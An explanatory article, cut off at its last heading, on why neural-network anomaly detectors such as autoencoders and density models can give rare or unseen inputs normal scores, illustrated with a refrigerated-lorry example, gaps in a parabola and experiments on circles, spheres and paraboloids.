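# Why rare or unseen inputs can look normal to neural networks that interpolate between their training examples

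## How a reconstruction or density score is meant to reveal unfamiliar inputs

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ from what is normal in a dataset or data stream. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, factories to find damaged parts, and particle physicists to look for collisions that no known process explains. An anomaly is any input that the detector's operators want it to flag, whether the training data contained no such inputs or only a few.

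An ordinary classifier rarely suits anomaly detection because it needs labelled examples of both normal and abnormal inputs. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies often don't exist. When there are a few, they seldom cover all the ways an input can be abnormal. Engineers therefore usually model only normal data. They train a neural network on data that are all or nearly all normal, and derive from it a function that gives each new input a single number, the anomaly score. The detector then flags any input that scores above a threshold the engineers choose.

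A neural network also produces outputs for inputs between its training examples, and these outputs tend to vary smoothly from one example to the next. So an input unlike anything in the training data can get a normal score.

### The autoencoder and its reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Its encoder *e* turns the input x, a list of n numbers, into a code z = e(x), a list of k numbers. Its decoder *g* turns the code back into a list of n numbers, x̂ = g(z). The number k is the latent dimension. The reconstruction error is the distance between the input and its rebuilt version, usually the mean squared error:

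E(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average of E over the training data. The anomaly score of a new input is then its value of E.

A refrigerated lorry with two thermometers side by side in its hold provides a simple example. Each input is a pair of readings, so n = 2. The lorry carries either frozen goods at about −20 °C or fresh goods at about 4 °C. With either load, two working thermometers agree to within a few tenths of a degree, so one number is enough to describe a normal pair. An autoencoder with k = 1 can use the average of the two readings as its code and output that average twice. It encodes the pair (−20.2, −19.8) as −20 and reconstructs it as (−20, −20), with an error of 0.04. If one thermometer breaks and the pair reads (−20, 4), the code is −8, the output is (−8, −8), and the error is 144, which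 is above almost any sensible threshold.

The fault shows up because the code is a single number, which cannot carry two independent readings. Training uses that number to encode how normal pairs vary, so the disagreement between the thermometers is lost. With k = 2, the network could simply copy both readings to its output, a solution called the identity shortcut, and the error would be zero for every pair, even when a thermometer is broken. *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), lists the latent dimension among the settings that an engineer has to tune for this reason. If it is too small, the network reconstructs normal inputs badly as well.

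### Likelihood as the alternative score

The second common score comes from a generative model, a network that learns a probability density p(x) over all possible inputs. The likelihood of an input is the density that the trained model assigns to it. Training looks for the parameters that make the training data as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log p(x) over the training set, and the anomaly score is the same quantity for a new input:

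S(x) = −log p(x)

A high score means a low density. Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. One widely used model of this kind, the normalizing flow, passes the input through a chain of invertible functions that make the data look like a simple bell curve. It computes the input's density exactly from that curve and from how much each function stretches or squeezes space.

A density score is closer to the formal definition of anomaly detection than reconstruction error is. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as all x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the true density of normal behaviour and τ is a threshold. Because p⁺ is usually unknown, the score must use the model's density p instead.

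Both scores assume that the network will reconstruct poorly, or rate as improbable, whatever it did not learn. For a density, the reason is that it must integrate to one over the whole space, so if training raises it around the examples, it must fall somewhere else. Reconstruction has no such constraint. The training loss rewards good copies of normal inputs but does not penalize good copies of anything else. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from this point. Only the narrowness of the code and any tendencies the network acquires in training can keep it from reconstructing unfamiliar inputs well.

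Few specialists now accept the assumption without question. Yamaç and colleagues say it is not generally reliable, and Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, argue that it fails even on simple data. Duarte and colleagues report that likelihood models do not always assign the expected low density to unfamiliar inputs when inputs have many dimensions.

### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

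A detector produces a false positive, or false alarm, when a normal input scores above the threshold, and a false negative when an anomaly scores below it and goes unflagged.

Suppose that five normal test inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four anomalies score 2.5, 6, 8 and 9. Each threshold buys fewer errors of one kind with more of the other:

| Threshold | False alarms among 5 normal inputs | Misses among 4 anomalies |
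|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 2 |

The better row depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Ruff and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and fraud as settings in which a miss is serious, and high-volume monitoring as one in which false alarms are the bigger problem. Engineers often set the threshold using the scores of normal data held out of training. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores flags about 5 per cent of normal inputs by construction, or 500 in every 10,000.

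Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs falsely flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. In the example, the four anomalies and five normal inputs form 20 pairs. The anomaly at 2.5 scores higher than two normal inputs, the one at 6 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to look *more* normal than normal inputs do.

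An AUROC of 0.8 is an average over all the anomalies in the test, so the detector can do much worse on some of them. By its score, the anomaly at 2.5 looks more anomalous than only two of the five normal inputs. If a whole class of anomalies scored the same, the AUROC for that class would be 0.4, and any threshold that caught them would also flag the other three normal inputs. Computing an AUROC also requires labelled anomalies, so it covers only the kinds that somebody thought to collect.

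### Three positions of an anomaly

Real inputs usually contain far more numbers than they have independent ways of varying, so they lie on or near a lower-dimensional curved surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all conceivable inputs. For the lorry, the space is the plane of all possible pairs of readings, and the manifold is the straight line where the two readings are equal. What the autoencoder does with an anomaly depends largely on where the anomaly lies relative to that line.

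The broken thermometer, at (−20, 4), lies off the manifold. Neither reading is odd alone; their combination is.

If the cooling unit fails with frozen goods in the hold, the hold may warm to −8 °C. Both thermometers still work, so the pair reads (−8, −8). This input is on the manifold but in a gap, a region with few or no training examples but with examples around it, here at −20 and at 4. The food is thawing, and the driver would want an alarm.

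In the third position, the input was present in training but rare. The engineer's training log of 10,000 readings may already contain one such breakdown, three readings near −8, that nobody removed because nobody had labelled the log. Ruff and colleagues call this contamination, and they consider training sets that are certified clean to be the exception in practice. The second and third positions overlap, since a gap may hold a handful of examples. But a rare anomaly can also go undetected without any interpolation, because the network may have learned it directly. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders learned to rebuild the anomalies that had slipped into their training data.

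"Rare" and "out-of-distribution" are different properties. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, however rare it is, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a detector for which cats are normal. A LaPerm, an uncommon breed, is a rare draw from the distribution of cats, while a dog comes from another distribution. In the lorry with the contaminated log, the reading of −8 is in-distribution and rare. An out-of-distribution input can also look common. If the data logger jams and repeats (−20, −20) all night, its output no longer comes from the process that generated the training data, but a score computed from one pair at a time cannot detect the fault because each pair falls where normal readings are most common.

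### The claim of 2021

In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, a study of autoencoders for particle physics, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) described how an autoencoder can miss anomalies. Neural networks tend to interpolate locally, filling a gap with a smooth function that depends mainly on the nearby training examples. An autoencoder may therefore rebuild undersampled or rare events with small error, even when those events are the anomalies it was supposed to find.

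The claim concerns these two positions because interpolation needs examples on more than one side. An input off the manifold has no such examples around it, so the network has to extrapolate. Batson and colleagues expect autoencoders to do this poorly, and poor reconstruction is what a detector's operator wants. In their example from particle collisions, an event with more particles than the background events lies on a different manifold, while a new particle that decays into the familiar number of products yields events on the same manifold, clustered at one value of the mass. They don't rule out autoencoders in physics, but they ask users to consider beforehand which of the two situations applies.

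The lorry's autoencoder behaves as the claim predicts. It averages −8 and −8, outputs −8 twice, and returns an error of zero for a temperature that may never have appeared in training. The example guarantees this result, because a rule as simple as "write the average twice" can't behave differently between the training examples. A large network can, and whether it does depends on how training shapes its function between those examples.

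### Low error without high density

For the lorry's autoencoder, the error formula simplifies to E = (x₁ − x₂)²/4. This score depends only on the difference between the two thermometer readings, so it cannot reflect how often a given temperature occurred.

A density score can. Suppose that the average of the two readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree around −20 for half the trips, and another around 4 for the other half. With natural logarithms, and with the true density in place of a learned one, the two scores compare as follows:

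| Pair of readings | Reconstruction error | −log density of the average |
|---|---|---|
| (−20, −20), ordinary frozen load | 0 | 1.6 |
| (−8, −8), if 3 readings in 10,000 cluster there | 0 | 9.0 |
| (−8, −8), if the log has no such cluster | 0 | 72.9 |
| (60, 60), fire in the hold | 0 | about 1,570 |

The last row is a case of extrapolation, since 60 °C lies beyond the edge of the training data. The autoencoder still gives it a perfect score because the row falls on the continuation of the straight line it learned. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders in general have points with zero error arbitrarily far from all the training data. They also construct a simple non-linear network that fails in the same way on data arranged along a diagonal, like the lorry's. Poor extrapolation can therefore be relied on to expose anomalies only in some directions.

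Yamaç and colleagues describe another way that low reconstruction error can coincide with low density. Suppose normal inputs are lists of three numbers, of the form (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0). Each kind fills a line. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both lines perfectly must also reconstruct the plane that contains them, so it returns (1, 1, 0) without error even though that point belongs to neither kind. It does reveal (0, 0, 1) as unfamiliar, with a mean squared error of 1/3, because that point lies outside the plane. A network with too little capacity reconstructs even normal inputs poorly, which causes false alarms. Yamaç and colleagues treat interpolation between groups of normal data and extrapolation beyond them as two forms of the same fault, in which the network can reproduce more than the normal data require. The two still differ for someone trying to repair a detector, because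 extra normal examples from a gap between groups don't show how the network behaves beyond the edge of the data.

If we knew the true density, the density column of the table would be a good reason to switch scores for this lorry. But a trained model only estimates the density, and it has few or no examples to correct that estimate in the gap and beyond the edge. Duarte and colleagues add that even a perfect estimate of the density does not guarantee good detection.

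## How a trained network fills a gap in its training data

A network with more adjustable numbers than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. One fit may run straight from each example to the next while another swings far up and down in between, and both have zero training error. The network's output in a gap therefore depends on some other part of the training as well as the examples. The clearest theory concerns a preference for small weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies the signals passing through it.

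### Small weights and changes of slope

The effect of small weights can be worked out exactly for a very simple network, with one input x, one output and a single layer of hidden units in between. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + … + c

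Each term is flat on one side of a threshold and slopes in a straight line on the other. The whole function is therefore made of straight pieces, and each unit adds one kink, where the slope changes by |v·w|.

Engineers often add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the sum of the squared weights, a technique called weight decay. A single unit then adds a penalty of (v² + w²)/2. For a slope change of 4, the penalty is 8.5 if v = 4 and w = 1, but only 4 if both weights are 2. In general, the smallest possible penalty for a kink equals the size of the kink, so keeping the weights small amounts to keeping the total change of slope small. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved this for networks with an unlimited number of hidden units. The minimum penalty for a function f is the larger of ∫|f″(x)| dx, which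 is its total change of slope, and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|, which depends only on its slopes at the far ends. The proof requires that there be no penalty on the numbers b, which set the thresholds.

This penalizes needless wiggles. If a flat line joins two examples, adding a triangular bump between them with slopes of 1 and −1 creates slope changes of 1, 2 and 1, which raises the penalty by 4 without improving the fit. Savarese and colleagues show that joining neighbouring examples with straight lines always attains the minimum penalty. Other functions can attain it too, because splitting one sharp bend into several gentler ones in the same direction doesn't change the penalty. The researchers trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty but produced different curves.

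*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) described all the curves that attain the minimum when the network also has an unpenalized straight-line term. Their shape depends on whether a path of straight lines joining the examples bends upwards or downwards at each one. Between two neighbours where the path bends in opposite directions, the curve must be straight. Between two neighbours where the path bends upwards, the curve may bend, but it can't rise above the straight line joining them or fall below the continuations of the straight pieces on either side. Where the path bends downwards at both, these limits are reversed. The curve is never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring examples, so it can't swing wildly in a gap.

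These theorems describe the minimum of the penalty but do not establish whether training reaches it. Hanin thinks it plausible that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, ends at such a curve when the weight penalty shrinks towards zero, but does not prove it. Hanin also cites an earlier result in which random noise added to the training outputs favours the same family of curves without any weight penalty.

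### A gap in a parabola

Suppose normal inputs are pairs (x, y) with y = x², plus random noise in y with a standard deviation of 0.05. The training data contain no pairs with x between −0.2 and 0.2. An autoencoder with latent dimension 1 can use x as its code, and its decoder then has to compute y from x. Suppose there are enough examples outside the gap for the decoder to average out the noise and follow the parabola there.

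The parabola has a height of 0.04 at both edges of the gap, so a straight bridge sits at y = 0.04. The true curve passes through 0 at the centre. The expected squared error in y for a new pair at the centre is the variance of the noise plus the square of the bridge's own error:

0.05² + 0.04² = 0.0025 + 0.0016 = 0.0041

If we double the width of the gap to 0.8, the bridge sits at 0.16 and the expected squared error becomes 0.0025 + 0.0256 = 0.0281. The last column of the table assumes a threshold that flags 5 per cent of ordinary pairs:

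| Width of gap | Error of the bridge at the centre | Expected squared error | Relative to noise alone | Pairs flagged at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0 | 0.0025 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.0041 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0281 | 11.2 | 89% |

So the same detector misses most anomalies at the centre of the narrow gap but catches most at the centre of the wide one.

A short derivation gives the general rule. Let w now be the width of the gap, m its centre and c the curvature f″ of the true curve, which we treat as constant across the gap. At a distance t from the centre, the curve has the height

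f(m + t) = f(m) + f′(m)·t + c·t²/2

The edges lie at t = −w/2 and t = +w/2. The height of a straight bridge at the centre is the average of the heights at the two edges. The terms in f′(m) cancel, leaving f(m) + c·w²/8. The bridge therefore misses the curve by c·w²/8, and for noise with standard deviation σ the expected squared error is

σ² + (c·w²/8)²

The miss is proportional to the curvature, c, times the square of the gap's width, so doubling the width multiplies the miss by 4 and the squared miss by 16. For the parabola, c is 2, and the miss equals the standard deviation of the noise at a width of about 0.45. On a straight stretch of the manifold, c is zero and a gap of any width goes unnoticed, as happened with the thawing food in the refrigerated lorry.

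The straight bridge is a pessimistic assumption about how well the network fills the gap. For closely spaced, noise-free points on the parabola, Hanin's theorem allows any height between −0.04 and 0.04 at the centre of the narrow gap. The upper limit is the straight bridge, and the lower limit is where the straight continuations of the curve from the two sides meet. The true value, 0, is halfway between these limits, so no curve the theorem allows is further from it at the centre than the bridge. A network whose hidden units apply a smooth function instead of a ReLU produces a curve that bends gradually and may continue the parabola's curvature into the gap. Savarese and colleagues also note that networks trained in practice may produce much smoother functions than a chain of straight lines. A more accurate guess at the missing arc would help someone predicting y from x, but it would make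 an anomaly detector flag fewer of the anomalies on that arc.

### What carries over to deep networks

Ongie and Soudry (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the theory to networks with several inputs. For these networks, the size of the weights needed to represent a function depends on its Radon transform, which adds up the function's values over flat slices of the input space, and is no longer a simple total of slope changes. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) derives a related bound for networks of finite width when the inputs stay within a bounded range. For deep networks of infinite width, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) studies predictions along the line through two training inputs and relates them to the hidden units' activation function.

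Autoencoders used in practice have several layers of finite width, and training changes the encoder and decoder together. The theorems on small weights don't cover this case, so the evidence that these networks fill gaps smoothly comes from experiments. Batson and colleagues report that on a simple open curve, their autoencoders' reconstruction error is no higher in a thinly sampled stretch than elsewhere, and rises only near the two ends.

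An autoencoder can rebuild inputs it has never seen, even though its code is narrow. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) prove in *Why should autoencoders work?* that, for any finite set of training examples on a smooth manifold of finite extent, some autoencoder with the same latent dimension as the manifold rebuilds all the examples almost perfectly. It also rebuilds the rest of the manifold, including the gaps between examples, except for a region that can be made as small as one likes. The proof shows only that such an autoencoder exists, and Kvalheim and Sontag stress that a learning algorithm may fail to find it. Other autoencoders fit the same examples but fail in the gaps, so the outcome depends on which one training produces.

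### Can a high-dimensional input lie between others?

In the parabola, the missing x of 0 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, but it is less obvious what "between" means for a photograph with thousands of pixels. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new input as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning that it is a weighted average of training inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. They argue that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, they cite a theorem that the hull is likely to contain a new point only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is some 11 trillion for d = 100.

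They also tested coordinates that a network had learned. A standard image classifier turned each image into 512 numbers, and they picked some of these at random. When they picked 10, 90 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell within the hull of the training images, but this dropped to 1 per cent when they picked 30. If neural networks always extrapolate, interpolation can hardly explain why they miss anomalies.

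The parabola shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Its missing point (0, 0) lies outside the convex hull of the remaining points, because any weighted average of them with x = 0 has a height of at least 0.04. Yet it has neighbours on both sides along the curve, and those neighbours determine the bridge. Balestriero and colleagues show that hull membership depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data, even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve. They themselves conclude that hull membership is a weak indicator of how well a network handles new inputs.

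Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that one should look for interpolation in the few coordinates that the network has learned to use. The experiments used classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). An autoencoder compressed the 128 activities in each classifier's last hidden layer into a shorter code, then rebuilt them from it. With a code of four or eight numbers, the classifier performed as well on the rebuilt activities as on the originals. In codes of up to eight numbers, nearly all test images lay within the convex hull of the training images, while in codes of sixteen numbers about half did.

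One objection is that compression pushes points into the hull whatever the data look like. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown this problem with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but two-dimensional drawings made with eight common methods did not preserve this. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on the classifier's accuracy partly answers the objection by showing that the small code keeps the information the classifier needs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. This can be true alongside Bonnasse-Gahot's result, because 64 coordinates are many more than the eight in the small code.

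Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result is that distance to the nearest training example predicted correct classification better than hull membership did. This held for the code of sixteen numbers, where some test images lay inside the hull and others outside. Images inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified, while those just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. This agrees with the parabola, where the error grows with the width of the gap. But the experiments measured the classification of ordinary test images, so they support the account of missed anomalies only indirectly.

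### Autoencoders that memorize their training data

If one of the simple one-dimensional networks in Hanin's theorem is trained as an autoencoder, its training examples all lie on the line "output equals input". Because that line has no bends, it is the only optimal solution, so the network copies every input that falls in a gap between examples. Large deep autoencoders can behave quite differently.

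In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small images from ImageNet until its loss was below 10⁻⁸. Each training image had become an attractor, a point that the network leaves unchanged and towards which it pulls nearby inputs. For a network with one input and one output, this happens if the slope of the function at the example is between −1 and 1. With an example at −20 and a slope of 0.5 around it, the network turns −18 into −19. Feeding −19 back in gives −19.5, and further repetitions approach −20. The researchers repeated this process from 40,000 unseen images and 20,000 samples of random noise and found no end points other than the training images.

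A strong pull of this kind would help a detector, because the network would turn an input from a gap into something like a stored example, producing a large reconstruction error. But detectors normally pass an input through the network only once. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that after one pass, the output for an unseen digit can look much like a copy of the input, even in a network that has stored 2,000 digits and would eventually turn the unseen digit into one of them over repeated passes. In one dimension, the network even reconstructs some point between any two neighbouring attractors perfectly. Just above the lower attractor the output is smaller than the input, and just below the upper one it is larger, so for a continuous function the two must be equal somewhere in between.

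It is also unclear how often real detectors memorize in this way. In tests on 100 images, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found attractors with every combination of hidden-unit function, training method and initial weights that made the loss small enough. Their proof covers only training on a single example. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) shows that with several examples, whether attractors form depends on the size of the input values. The networks in the main experiments were also very large for their few hundred or few thousand examples, and were trained almost to zero error. Using a large network doesn't guarantee that it will memorize in the helpful way. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that the excess capacity of deep autoencoders can lead to small reconstruction errors for anomalies too.

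### Rare inputs in the training data

The effect of anomalies left in the training data depends on where they lie. In the parabola's narrow gap, the network already rebuilds most missing pairs well enough for them to pass as normal, so adding one to the training data changes little. In the wide gap, a single anomaly at (0, 0) splits the gap of 0.8 into two gaps of 0.4 if the network fits it. The largest expected squared error then falls from 0.0281 to 0.0041, and a detector that caught most anomalies in the gap now misses most of them.

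A rare input far from all common ones gets no such help, so the network has to learn it separately, which takes capacity and training time. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) followed this process on handwritten digits in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*. Zeros were normal and made up 95 per cent of the training images, and twos were the anomalies. At first the reconstruction error fell much faster for the zeros, which were so numerous that they dominated the average loss. After a few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the zeros had little error left to correct. The twos, which still had large errors, then had more influence on the updates, and their error fell faster. By the time training converged, after more than 4,000 epochs, the autoencoder reconstructed both digits equally well.

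Stopping training early preserves some of the difference between the two digits, but the network has not yet learned to rebuild zeros accurately, so the threshold has to be higher. Beggel and colleagues note that a smaller network has the same drawback.

The same study suggests that contamination doesn't explain every miss. Beggel and colleagues reduced the share of twos in the training data to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent, or about six images, and tested the detector on twos and on digits that were absent from training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The plain autoencoder scored 0.69 on both the twos and the unseen digits with 1 per cent contamination, and 0.68 on both with 0.1 per cent. At such low rates, training on some twos made no measurable difference. Either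 the network did not learn them separately, or doing so added nothing to its general ability to rebuild digits. The result doesn't show whether that ability comes from interpolation, because nobody established where the other digits lie relative to the zeros and twos.

Beggel and colleagues tried to find likely anomalies during training and remove them. They used an adversarial autoencoder, which is trained to arrange its codes in a bell-shaped cloud, and discarded images whose codes lay at the edges. With 1 per cent contamination, this raised the balanced accuracy on twos from 0.69 to 0.94. Removal accounted for only 0.03 of that gain, since the adversarial autoencoder reached 0.91 without it. That network also had a latent dimension of 2 instead of 32, and its score used the code's likelihood as well as the reconstruction error. On the harder task of detecting pullovers among T-shirts,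 removal raised the accuracy more, from 0.70 to 0.81.

Contamination can also harm a detector when it scores inputs against its training data. Goodge et al. (2022), in *ARES*, judge an input by comparing its reconstruction error and the density of its code with those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. With 100 neighbours, the AUROC on handwritten digits fell from 0.98 with clean data to 0.93 with 2 per cent contamination. They attribute the decline to anomalies among those neighbours, which make a new anomaly look less unusual.

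Several other remedies rely on the fact that a network learns isolated anomalies late. *Modified Autoencoder Training and Scoring for Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Merrill and Eskandarian, 2020) changes both how an autoencoder is trained and how it scores inputs, for use with unlabelled data. A thesis on the method, *Modified Kernel Principal Component Analysis and Autoencoder Approaches to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, proposes scoring each input by its errors throughout training, so that an input learned late keeps a high score even if the network eventually reconstructs it well. The thesis also proposes a loss designed to keep anomalous examples from influencing the weights. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) tracks how closely the direction of each input's reconstruction matches that of the input early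 in training. The method removes inputs for which this match develops unusually, then trains the detector on the rest, without needing to know how many anomalies there are.

These methods get a weaker signal when a rare input lies between common ones. The network can reconstruct it about as early in training as its neighbours, so its training history may look normal. And if the gap is narrow or the manifold is nearly straight there, removing the input from the training data would barely raise the network's error on it, because the network would fill the gap from the neighbours.

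## Circles, spheres and paraboloids with a region removed

An experimenter has to know exactly where the missing inputs lie to separate interpolation from other causes of high or low error. This is rarely possible with real data, so Batson and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, a sphere, a bowl-shaped paraboloid and a double cone, which all have simple formulas. In some runs they left part of a shape out of the training data and then tested the network there. Real data can have similar shapes. For example, photographs of an object making one full turn form a closed loop in the space of images, because the last photograph matches the first.

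The autoencoders were fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each had one hidden layer of 64 units before the code and another after it, and the hidden units applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The code had the same dimension as the shape, one for the circle and two for the surfaces. Each autoencoder was trained for 20,000 epochs to minimize the squared distance between input and output, using 1,000 points for the circle and 3,000 for each surface.

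### Why a one-number code fails on a circle

A point on a circle has two coordinates, but its angle alone identifies it. A network made of continuous functions can't use the angle as a one-number code for the whole circle, because the angle jumps from almost 360° back to 0° at the end of each turn and continuous functions can't produce a jump.

As the input travels once round the circle, the code changes continuously and returns to its starting value. The code is lowest at one point and highest at another, and these two points divide the circle into two arcs. Along each arc the code takes every value between the lowest and the highest, so at least two points on the circle share each of those values. The decoder receives only the code, so it returns the same output for all points that share a code and can reconstruct at most one of them correctly.

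A similar argument shows how large the error must be. Let h be the code of a point minus the code of the point opposite. After half a turn the two points have swapped places, so h has changed sign. A continuous function that changes sign passes through zero, so some pair of opposite points shares a code. On a circle of radius 1 these points are 2 apart, and any output is at least 1 away from one of them. This holds for a network of any size, however long it trains.

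The average error can still be small if one arc is very long and the other very short. The network then rebuilds the long arc accurately, but on the short arc the code runs back through all its values and the outputs sweep round nearly the whole circle. Batson and colleagues found this pattern, with an error at the break point, in the middle of the short arc, about 1,000 times that of a typical point.

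A detector would raise a false alarm at the break, although nothing distinguishes that part of the circle from the rest. The training points were evenly spaced, and the break's location depended only on the random initial weights and the randomness of training. Batson and colleagues also varied the network's width, depth and activation function, and the training algorithm. Some of these changes narrowed the break, but it still covered several of the 1,000 training points. With only 20 training points and 100,000 epochs, the standard network still failed to rebuild at least one point. With 12, it memorized them all but rebuilt the rest of the circle poorly.

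Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) prove a general rule in *Autoencoding Dynamics* that a continuous encoder and decoder with a code of k numbers can rebuild a whole data manifold exactly if and only if the manifold fits into k-dimensional space without tearing or overlapping itself. A circle doesn't fit into a line this way, and a sphere doesn't fit into a plane. Such a mismatch is called a topological obstruction, because topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a curve closes on itself. De Haan (2018) had already ruled out ordinary flat codes for such manifolds in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding*.

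### A sparse arc that looks like a success

Batson and colleagues next drew the training points from a bell curve centred on one side of the circle, with a standard deviation of 60°. On the opposite side, the points were about 2 per cent as dense as at the centre. The break point moved into this sparse region. Rare inputs had high error and common ones low error, so someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the detector worked.

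But thin sampling alone doesn't raise the error, as we saw with the open curve. The error on the circle is high because its closed shape forces a break somewhere. Training tends to put the break where there are fewest training points, since it adds least to the average loss there. Because the circle needs only one break, the network would probably rebuild a second sparse arc as well as it rebuilds the sparse stretch of an open curve, and anomalies on that arc would pass as normal.

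### A sphere without its equator

A sphere with one point removed can be flattened into a plane, much as some world maps show the whole globe except one pole. An autoencoder with a two-number code therefore rebuilt most of a complete sphere well, but its error was about 1,000 times higher around one random point.

A break can fall inside the arc removed from a circle, but the region removed from a sphere can be an entire ring, and a break at one point covers little of it. Batson and colleagues removed all training points with a height z between −0.1 and 0.1, a band around the equator that makes up 10 per cent of the surface. The trained network typically broke at one random place on the equator and rebuilt the rest with low error, so a detector would catch the few anomalies near the break and miss the others.

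Removing the band leaves two separate caps, each of which can be flattened without tearing, so the network could have avoided any break in the training data. Batson and colleagues occasionally obtained a network that output two separate caps, but networks with a single break were much more common and had a lower overall loss. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore score the same anomalies differently.

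This result applies to a narrow gap. A straight bridge between the edges of the two caps would pass within 0.005 of the true equator. Doubling a gap's width quadruples this distance, so for a band twice as wide it would be about 0.02. The experiment doesn't show how wide a band can be before its anomalies stand out.

### A bowl without its bottom

On the sphere, a forced break and a filled gap occur together. The paraboloid z = x² + y² has no forced break, because two numbers, x and y, already encode every point on it perfectly. Batson and colleagues used the surface up to z = 4 and removed the part below z = 0.2, which leaves a hole about 0.9 across in a bowl 4 across.

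The network rebuilt the missing bottom of the bowl with much lower error than the rim, where the error was highest. Even the worst error was less than a hundredth of the worst error on the sphere without its equator. Since a bowl has no topological obstruction, the low error in the hole must come from interpolation. Training points surround the hole but lie on only one side of the rim, so Batson and colleagues treat rebuilding the rim as extrapolation, which accounts for its higher error. A detector needs the error to be higher on anomalies than on normal points, but here any threshold low enough to flag the points in the hole would also flag many of the normal points at the rim.

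The network also seems to have fit the hole better than a flat surface across it would. A flat surface would miss the bottom of the bowl by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. Points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so the worst squared error on the sphere can hardly have exceeded 4, which puts the worst error on the bowl at no more than about 0.04. The error in the hole was much lower than that, so the network must have continued some of the bowl's curvature into the hole, which is plausible with smooth hidden units.

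The double cone, two cones joined at their bases, shows that high error can also occur where training points are most plentiful. Batson and colleagues sampled it evenly by height. Because the cones narrow towards their tips, points a tenth of the way from a tip to the equator, the widest part, are ten times as dense as those at the equator. The double cone has the topology of a sphere, so the network's reconstruction had to break somewhere, and it broke in the thinly sampled middle. The error also peaked at both tips, because a smooth function reproduces sharp points poorly. When the researchers removed the equator from the training data, the break moved there and the network filled in the rest of the equator with low error, but the peaks at the tips remained. On such a shape, a common, normal input can score as more anomalous than one that was absent from training.

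### Changing the size of the code

Giving the network a smaller latent dimension makes the problem worse. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) prove that if the code has fewer numbers than the manifold has dimensions, every patch of the manifold, however small, contains points whose reconstruction error cannot fall below some fixed amount. Batson and colleagues saw this on the sphere, where a network with a one-number code rebuilt only a random curve on the surface well.

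A larger code can remove the false alarms but may cause more misses. With a two-number code, the circle's autoencoder had no break, but it had learned the identity shortcut. Its error was similarly low almost everywhere in the square around the circle, even far from the training data. Even when a larger code has room for the whole shape without permitting the shortcut, training may not find the solution. Batson and colleagues trained networks with a three-number code on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, placed in four-dimensional space. A torus fits into three dimensions, but most of the networks pinched it in two places and rebuilt it poorly.

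### Small average error, large worst error

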